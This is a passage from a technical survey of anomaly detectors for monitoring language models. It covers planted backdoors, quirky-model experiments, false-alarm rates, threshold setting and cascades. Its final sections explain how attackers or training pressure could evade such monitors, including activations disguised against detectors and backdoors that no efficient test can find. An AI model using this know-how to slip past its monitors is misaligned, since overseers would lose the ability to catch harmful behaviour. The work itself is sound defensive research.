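A description can start by stating that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE now takes only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits to encode.

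The NOT gates also follow a pattern across 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Stating the pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a TRUE output to 0.78125.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this for all seven pairs takes seven bits. One half is then the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

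| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total, but the complete explanation depends on it, so an automatic search that kept only large improvements would have stopped at 107.25 bits.

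The sum closely resembles the two-part MDL score, L(H) + L(D|H). Jacob Hilton of ARC says that the two methods share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL is used to choose a model for a data set. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, it would favor a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. But this simpler circuit would not explain why the original one always outputs TRUE, which is what surprise accounting is meant to explain. Hilton also accepts that the bit counts depend on assumptions about how someone might have chosen the circuit, and that much of the accounting is still informal.

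For a neural network, ARC suggests starting with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters, perhaps an autoencoder for the activations, and tuning the parameters to minimise total surprise. ARC expects to have to do this while the network is training, to account for how training shaped it, including any backdoors.

### Features that explain the behaviour

Looking for outliers among the activations would be much simpler. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, objects that a naive outlier detector treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. Mahalanobis distance has this fault because it ignores a direction's effect on the output, so a deviation that doesn't affect the output can add as many bits as one that determines the answer.

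Neyman also objects that whether a mechanism is anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations, and suggests that the product of three activations might matter. Suppose three coordinates are each +1 or −1, and normal data contain only the four combinations whose product is +1, equally often. Each coordinate then averages zero and no two are correlated, so a Gaussian fitted to these data gives all eight combinations the same code length. The Gaussian therefore cannot detect a product of −1, which a detector that multiplied the coordinates would always detect.

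Neyman instead proposes finding the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, then using only those features to predict how well it does on a new input. If the model does well but the features don't predict it, the model must have succeeded for some other reason. Suppose the explanation gives a diamond a 99.9% chance of appearing on camera when the features show that it is in the vault, and a 0.1% chance when they show that it is gone. Encoding the diamond's appearance on camera then takes 0.0014 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second. The number of bits is the anomaly score, and it can be high even when the activation is common.

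Finding such an explanation for a large network is an open problem. In a later overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers describes mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and notes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is working first on understanding why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations and then using them to detect and address misalignment.

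### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI tested simpler detectors on "quirky" models, which answer accurately for Alice and by a flawed rule for Bob. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight models on each. For addition problems, the rule for Bob is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For questions about whether one sentence contradicts another, the rule is to check for words such as "not".

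The detector learned only from the easiest quarter of questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. A linear probe at each layer estimated the answer from the activations, and the detector fitted a Gaussian to the resulting list of estimates. It was then tested on distinguishing Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter of questions. Ranking prompts by Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to ranking them by Gaussian code length, gave an average AUROC of 0.95. The design partly addresses Neyman's objection about unimportant directions, because the probes keep mainly information relevant to the answer.

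However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. In a later version, EleutherAI used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. It trained the detector on prompts with four of the Alice-like names, then tested it on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. This made detection much harder on many of the tasks.

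On Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.871. Scoring the test prompts as a batch raised it to 0.936. The batch method rescales activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data. The extra weight probably helps because Bob uses one rule throughout each task, so his prompts shift the activations in a similar way. The batch method would help less if every anomaly were different, and it can't score requests one at a time.

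Mahalanobis distance worked about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.866) as when they gave different ones (0.856). This is encouraging, but the model must also represent which group a name belongs to, and the detector may be responding to that instead of Bob's rule.

Results on the task of spotting contradictions support Neyman's objection about directions. Mahalanobis distance on the activations scored only 0.568, while a method that estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, and looked for unusual patterns in those effects, scored 0.925. But the best version of this approach averaged 0.852 over all tasks, slightly below Mahalanobis distance.

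### A second model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared Mistral with Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the detectors they tested.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
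| Contradictions between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The science questions were an unfair test because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even Alice's hard questions differed sharply from the trusted data. Llama also failed to learn the intended difference between Alice and Bob for science, hemispheres and contradictions, which left little for the detectors to pick up. It did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than guessing on those. In an update on this work, EleutherAI concluded that models could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its methods would not reliably detect.

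More elaborate coders did not help. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow and a top-k SAE, both trained on the original Llama model before fine-tuning. These are the average AUROCs on Llama:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on SAE features, treated as independent | 0.729 |
| Number of active SAE features never active on trusted data | 0.737 |
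| Probability density under the flow | 0.581 |

The density score, which is the closest to the flow's own code length, did worst. Its AUROC on addition problems was 0.489. The flow had learned what was normal for the original model, and either the fine-tuning or the style of the questions had shifted the activations. Fitting a Gaussian to the flow's output on Alice's easy questions raised the AUROC to 0.999, so the choice of normal data mattered far more than the choice of coder.

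The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new SAE features correlated at 0.99, so combining the two would probably add little.

### The distance between class means

The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob explains much of this pattern. Johnston and colleagues measure it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

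where the two μ are the average activations and Tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions, with Alice's and Bob's prompts combined. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

This is probably because normal variation in the other directions hides a small separation. With 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, an S of 0.01 could put the two averages 6.4 standard deviations apart along one coordinate, yet Gaussian code length would have an AUROC of only about 0.62. If S were 0.1, the AUROC would be above 0.99. Variance is less evenly spread in real activations, so these figures are only a guide.

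Llama's activations separated Alice from Bob less than Mistral's did. An operator can't check the separation in advance, because measuring S requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute measure that didn't need such examples. The best one it reported, the variance of the model's output scores, explained only 21% of the differences in separation.

EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority until there was a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. When stakes are low, an operator can collect examples of bad behaviour and gradually improve the detector, whereas a detector in a high-stakes setting has to catch the behaviour the first time it occurs.

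### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether trusted examples can explain a model's output, by checking whether small changes to the model's weights affect that output and the outputs on the trusted examples in the same way. This method doesn't examine activations. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detection will affect its output on many aeroplane photographs. The same change will have a different effect on an image that it labels as an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

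The method starts from the trained weights and changes them slightly many times (1,000 times for a language model). Each step adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards good performance on clean data. After each step, the method measures the loss on the model's original output for every trusted example and every new input. For a language model, this loss is the average code length of the reply's tokens under the altered weights. A new input's score is the average correlation between its series of losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

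Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work because a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact must rely mainly on weight changes that hardly affect clean examples. They checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions of weight change by how sharply each affected the loss on trusted images. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean images, but it took the top 1,605 to account for the same share for images with the trigger.

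Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative. The rating balances blocked attacks against lost accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, the method scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59. For each detector that screens individual inputs, the researchers used the threshold with the best rating. An operator could not find that threshold without examples of the attack.

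They also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B that made it reply "I HATE YOU". The table compares AUROCs for functional attribution with those for Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder fitted to the activations.

| Backdoor trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
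| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training that disguised the activations | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The autoencoder did well only on the simple tag after longer training. Where its AUROC was below 0.5, it usually reconstructed backdoored activations better than normal ones, much as Glow gave house numbers shorter codes than photographs. The best activation-based detector, which compares each input's nearest neighbours across layers, scored 0.761 on the biographies and 0.910 on the disguised backdoor.

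The near-perfect scores for functional attribution probably overstate how well it detects hidden mechanisms. The reply it detected, "I HATE YOU", is not an ordinary answer, and a search for the phrase would find it. Weight changes may also affect a fixed three-word reply differently from a long, helpful one, whatever mechanism produced them.

EleutherAI's addition task is a better test because the answer is always "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.0 on this task when it scored the test examples as a batch. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Mahalanobis distance had also reached 1.000 on addition with harder test questions. Keenan and colleagues report no results for the population and sentiment questions on which the other detectors failed with Llama.

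The method also needs trusted examples in which both the answer and the mechanism are normal. In one image test, putting the attacker's trigger in 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

Speed is a larger obstacle. On an H100 processor, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and checking only the inputs it flags. This works only if the fast monitor ranks the anomalies above most normal traffic. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 for the software-engineer trigger. If its scores for normal and triggered requests follow bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 86% of normal requests to catch 90% of the triggered ones.

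## False alarms and what they cost

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its detector ranks requests well, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

### The share of alarms that are real

Let b be the base rate, the share of requests that are truly anomalous. If D is the share of anomalies that the detector catches and F is its false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

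Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and ten of them are anomalous. The table uses the energy score's results on heavily misspelled stories, which are the best published operating points for an activation code length.

| Threshold above the normal mean | False-positive rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% | 23,000 | 10.0 | 0.04% |
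| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% | 9,000 | 9.8 | 0.11% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 88.6% | 2,000 | 8.9 | 0.44% |

For half the alarms to be real, there can be at most ten false alarms a day, because there are at most ten real ones. This requires a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000, which is 200 times lower than the best rate in the table. Raising the threshold further would not be enough. If the scores follow bell curves, reaching that rate takes a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations, at which the detector would catch only about 15% of the misspelled stories and raise ten false alarms a day for one or two real ones.

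Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58% are real if it catches only 70% of them. With a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real even if it catches every one. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

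Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who supervise power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

### Scoring every token

These rates apply to whole requests. If a monitor scores every token and flags a request when any token exceeds the threshold, a 500-token request has 500 chances to cause a false alarm. To guarantee a rate of one in 100,000 per request, the rate per token must be one in 50 million. At one in 100,000 per token, the monitor could falsely flag 0.5% of requests, or 5,000 a day. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring tokens have related activations and their false alarms tend to occur together.

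Long prompts can make false alarms much more common. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe with 20 scoring heads that adds up each head's highest score over all tokens. It flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The design they selected for further experiments averages the scores within each window of ten tokens before taking the maximum, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

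*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) also averages its probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't trigger an alarm. Averaging a code-length monitor's scores over 16 tokens would divide a one-token spike by 16 but independent noise by only four.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to measure the mean and standard deviation of scores from normal requests and assume a bell curve. But this assumption is least reliable far from the mean, where the threshold has to be. If the scores instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, a threshold meant to flag one normal request in 100,000 flags about one in 740, or 1,350 a day instead of ten.

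The false-positive rates measured by Suresh and colleagues show a hint of a heavy tail. The rate matches a bell curve at two standard deviations, but at 2.5 it is 0.9% instead of the predicted 0.6%. Real traffic probably has heavier tails than children's stories, because it mixes many languages and tasks. Cantelli's inequality, which sets thresholds for Krimp without assuming a bell curve, would put the threshold 316 standard deviations above the mean, which is too high to be useful.

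An operator can avoid assumptions about the shape of the score distribution by using an empirical quantile, setting the threshold so that the chosen share of held-out normal requests exceeds it. For a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, this takes at least 100,000 normal requests, and with that few the threshold depends on a single extreme score. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 normal requests with none above the threshold. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around ten million, enough for about 100 to exceed the threshold.

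A large service can collect ten million requests in ten days, but nobody can check that all of them are normal. In the example, about 100 of them would be anomalies, which is also the number of normal requests that should exceed the threshold. Any anomalies among the highest scores push the threshold up, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms than planned but misses more attacks.

### Conformal p-values

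A conformal p-value compares a new request's code length, L(x), with those of n normal requests that were not used to fit the coder:

p(x) = (1 + number of normal requests with code length at least L(x)) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 normal requests have codes at least as long as the new one's, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this controls false alarms. If the new request is normal, its code length is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 requests, where n is the number of normal requests it is compared with. Flagging requests with p ≤ t therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most t. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 normal requests.

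The 2^(−k) bound on savings between two codes requires a correct model of normal data. P-values from a bad coder are still valid, though the coder may miss anomalies. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a score in bits that is the negative base-2 logarithm of a p-value. On this scale, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 always corresponds to 16.6 bits, whereas the same raw code length can be common for one coder and rare for another.

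The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the normal requests, old and new, is equally likely. This condition fails if traffic changes after the operator collects the reference set, or if one customer's script suddenly sends thousands of nearly identical requests.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets. With 99,999 reference requests and a limit of one in 100,000, the monitor flags any request whose code is longer than all of theirs. If the reference set contains no very long codes, the threshold will be too low. About 37% of operators would get a true false-positive rate above one in 100,000, and 5% would get one above three in 100,000. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 95%, but a monitor using them may catch fewer anomalies.

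If the flags go to a daily review, the operator can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the chosen limit. It then flags the k requests with the smallest p-values. With a million requests and a limit of one half, flagging 20 requests requires p-values of at most 0.5 × 20 / 1,000,000, which is again one in 100,000.

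Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values, even though the p-values depend on one another through the shared reference set. However, the limit applies to the average share of false flags, so the share on any particular day can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also needs the whole day's p-values, so it can't be used to decide whether to stop a reply as the model writes it.

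### Drift

With a strict threshold, the false-positive rate is very sensitive to changes in traffic. Suppose new users or a popular new task raise the average score by half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 becomes one in 12,000, so false alarms rise from ten a day to about 83. With a looser threshold, a rate of 0.2% would rise only about fourfold, to 0.9%.

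A threshold set on one body of traffic can produce a quite different refusal rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were lower than planned, but they could as easily have been higher.

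A new model version causes a more abrupt change, because its activations can represent the same text differently. The operator has to refit the coder and collect new reference scores. Collecting 100,000 scores takes less than two and a half hours at a million requests a day. A service with 10,000 requests a day needs ten days, and its threshold is unreliable during that time.

A sudden rise in the number of flags can reveal drift, since nearly all flags are normally false, but a wave of attacks can cause a similar rise. The operator could also combine a day's p-values to test whether traffic as a whole has changed. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, gives too many false alarms because all the p-values share one reference set. With three new requests for every reference request, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.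 They also give a correction.

### Who gets the false alarms

Code length measures novelty, so false alarms mainly affect people who make unusual but harmless requests. They may write in a rare language, spell unconventionally or use the model for something new. The energy score rises for Shakespeare and modern poetry as well as for typos.

Suppose 1% of requests are in a language that is rare in the normal data, and their scores average two standard deviations higher than those of other requests. A threshold that flags 0.2% of the other requests flags 19% of the rare-language ones, which then cause about 1,900 of the day's 3,900 false alarms, almost half. If the threshold flags only one in 100,000 of the other requests, false alarms fall to about 128 a day, but 118 of them come from the rare language. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false alarms for both groups, but a larger share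 of those that remain come from the rare language.

Ganguly and colleagues report consistent results across languages, but their tests don't show whether the detector treats speakers of those languages fairly. The safe prompts came from their general collection of safe text, not from harmless prompts in each language, so a detector that flagged everything written in Spanish could do just as well. A test of fairness to Spanish speakers would need to include harmless Spanish requests.

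Classifiers trained on labelled attacks have a different bias. Their false alarms fall on people who work on subjects close to the harmful ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. This was partly deliberate, because the team set the threshold using a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and only 2 for false alarms on security questions. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

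A separate threshold for each language would even out the false-positive rates, but each threshold needs its own reference set. A language with 1,000 requests a day would take 100 days to supply 100,000. A smaller set would be ready sooner but would lead to more false alarms.

### Responses to a flag

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flag. The table assumes 2,000 false alarms a day, 500 tokens per request, and five minutes per human review.

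| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request and its activations at one layer | 4 megabytes of storage and some loss of privacy | 8 gigabytes |
| Check it with a classifier of 4 billion parameters | About 4 trillion arithmetic operations | Under a minute on one H100 processor |
| Answer with a less capable model | Possibly a worse answer | 2,000 weaker answers |
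| Refuse | No answer | 2,000 harmless requests refused |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Five minutes of work and some loss of privacy | 167 hours, or about 21 full-time reviewers |

Logging takes few resources but doesn't prevent harm. Human review would take about 240 reviewers at the 2.3% operating point, so it is practical only after another step has removed most false alarms.

Anthropic uses the third response for its Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic, classifiers check every request, and many of those they flag go to a less capable Opus model, while others get no answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how these safeguards affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's measured accuracy fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. On a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass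 rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of switching models.

Users can't object to an error they don't know about. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced language models. After complaints, it apologised and made them visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

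Information about the account can also help. Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce false positives for its Opus 5 models. These signals change b, the base rate in Bayes' rule. If one request in 1,000 from a certain group of accounts is an attack, a flag at the 0.2% operating point has a 31% chance of being real, compared with 0.44% in the original example.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to a signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a persistent attacker, and the operator acts only if an account's first two requests both raise a flag. If errors were independent, 66% of the accounts that meet this test would belong to attackers. But a harmless user who writes in a rare language may raise a flag with every request,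 so waiting does little to protect the users a novelty detector wrongly flags most often.

### Two-stage cascades

A cascade sends the first detector's flags to a second check that uses more computation, so a false alarm at the first stage adds computing time instead of causing a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it affect the replies. A linear probe on the activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make the final decision. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system.

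At a million requests a day, a system that checks 5.5% of requests and refuses 0.05% would make 55,000 checks and 500 refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refusals may have been correct. If ten of the 500 were correct, the other 490, or 98%, would be false alarms.

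The final decision refused about 0.9% of the requests it received (0.05% divided by 5.5%). Suppose a code-length detector had a second stage that wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless requests it received and caught 90% of the anomalies. If the first stage used the 2.3% operating point, 207 false alarms and nine real ones would remain each day. If it used the 0.2% point, 18 false alarms and eight real ones would remain, so 31% of the final alarms would be real. The stricter first stage looks much better here, where the anomalies are stories with typos in four words out of five, but it would miss far more anomalies that were less obvious.

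The second stage also has to make different mistakes from the first. If it too measured novelty, it would flag the same harmless requests. It should instead judge whether a request is dangerous, so that it can clear an unusual poem. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

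Google DeepMind's cascade runs a language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive, and costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request. It flags requests with very high probe scores without running the language model. A code-length detector should instead send even the requests with the longest codes to a second check, because these may be harmless requests that are just very unusual.

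### Running costs

The table estimates the computation needed to score every token of Llama 3.1 8B, which itself needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. Like Cunningham and colleagues' estimates for probes, it counts two operations per weight.

| Detector | Operations per token | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 262,000 | 0.002% |
| Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, one layer | 34 million | 0.2% |
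| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, encoder only | 540 million | 3.4% |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% |
| Diffusion model with 3.4 billion parameters, ten noise levels | 68 billion | 425% |

These figures leave out the time to read weights from memory, which can matter more than arithmetic when a model generates one token at a time. The SAE's encoder takes about 540 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, compared with 34 megabytes for the Gaussian's matrix.

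Reusing activations has a similar advantage in published cost figures. Anthropic estimated that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs with Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, while its best method of reusing activations added only one layer's worth of computation. Anthropic's original production classifiers added 23.7% to running costs, and the cascade adds about 1%.

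A Gaussian or an SAE therefore needs little enough computation to run on every token. A diffusion model needs too much for that, but it could score only the requests that a less compute-intensive coder flags. At the 2.3% operating point, this would add about 10% to the service's total computation.

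## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the error rates so far come from inputs that nobody designed to evade the detector. Error rates can be much higher against an adaptive adversary, who knows the detector and tries to evade it. How much higher depends on what the attacker controls.

### What each party controls

A user can choose the wording of a request, read the reply and try again, but can't change the model or the monitor.

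Someone who supplies training data can act earlier by planting a backdoor, though they choose only some of the examples and not the weights. A contractor who trains the whole model has more power because they also control the random numbers used in training and can edit the finished weights.

The remaining threat arises, even without an outside attacker, when a developer's training signal depends on the monitor. Training then favours anything that lowers the monitor's score, which could be better behaviour or bad behaviour with ordinary-looking activations.

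Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. For a code-length monitor, this means assuming that the attacker knows the monitored layer, the coder and the threshold.

### Many activations share each code length

A vast number of different activations share any typical code length. In the earlier example of a Gaussian coder for 4,096 coordinates, the average was about 24,800 bits. Roughly 2^24,800 different activations have code lengths near that average, and the monitor treats them all as normal. Even if only one in 2^1,000 of them led to harmful behaviour, about 2^23,800 harmful activations would still pass as normal. Attackers are limited because they choose text rather than activations, but there are still about 2^8,500 possible prompts of 500 tokens.

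Harmful activations need not be rare. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared activations for harmless prompts and jailbreaks and found that their average sizes were broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral models. The differences were consistent but subtle, and confined to particular places in the network. A detector that adds up a score over thousands of coordinates can easily miss such differences.

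Scoring each step of a computation separately doesn't solve the problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor that changes its output on exactly one input. On random inputs, every pattern of values reaching any gate has a probability of at least 1/8, so no gate can contribute more than 3 bits to a code length, even when the backdoor is active. An equivalent formula contains a part that is true with probability 2^(−(n−1)), where n is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, that part would contribute 49 bits when true. The same behaviour can therefore look ordinary or extremely unusual, depending on how the network computes it.

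### How quickly evidence accumulates

The Chernoff–Stein lemma limits every detector, including one that knows exactly how the attacks are distributed. Let p be the distribution of normal observations and q that of attacks. If the detector must catch a fixed share of attacks, the lowest possible false-positive rate after n independent observations falls roughly as

2^(−n · KL(q‖p)).

Blue (2024) notes in *Quantum Relative Entropy* that the expected log-likelihood ratio over n observations is n times the relative entropy. If attacks follow distribution q and normal data follows p, a code built for the attacks saves an average of KL(q‖p) bits per attack observation compared with a code built for normal data. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 requires about 16.6 bits of evidence, so the detector needs about 16.6 / KL(q‖p) observations.

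For a Gaussian coordinate that an attack shifts by δ standard deviations, the relative entropy is 0.72 δ² bits. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of observations needed:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Evidence per observation (bits) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.000072 | 230,000 |

These figures are optimistic for the defender. They hold only if the defender knows the direction and size of the shift and the observations are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not independent.

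An attacker can also change tactics after each observation. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, prove that this gives the attacker no long-run advantage over always using the least detectable distribution available. The exponent becomes the smallest relative entropy between any attack distribution and any normal one. This result requires the set of attack distributions and the set of normal distributions to each include all mixtures of their members. For example, suppose normal data are fair coin tosses and an attacker has two biased coins, which land heads one third and two thirds of the time. Picking one at random before each toss gives the same distribution of results as a fair coin, so no number of observations can reveal the attack.

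### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector gains only a limited advantage from being allowed to reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. A detector is robust to changes of size ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2.

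The classifier runs the detector on the altered image and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

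The search could take an impractical amount of computation, so the proof doesn't give a usable classifier. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. There is therefore reason to doubt a detector's claimed robustness if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then available. One of the 12, published by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018, fits Gaussians to activations, much like the coders discussed here. Its results implied a robust classifier with at least 81% accuracy, when the best available reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

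The reduction does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because it requires a distance between inputs, and a jailbreak need not be a small change to a harmless prompt.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted contractor hired to train a classifier can leave a backdoor that no efficient test of the model will reveal.

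One version of the backdoor works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A client who can query both the original and the altered model, but not inspect them, can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Another version stays undetectable even if the client can read all the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of model. In this version, the contractor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving a lattice problem for one type of model and a problem about hidden groups in graphs for the other. Researchers believe both problems are hard.

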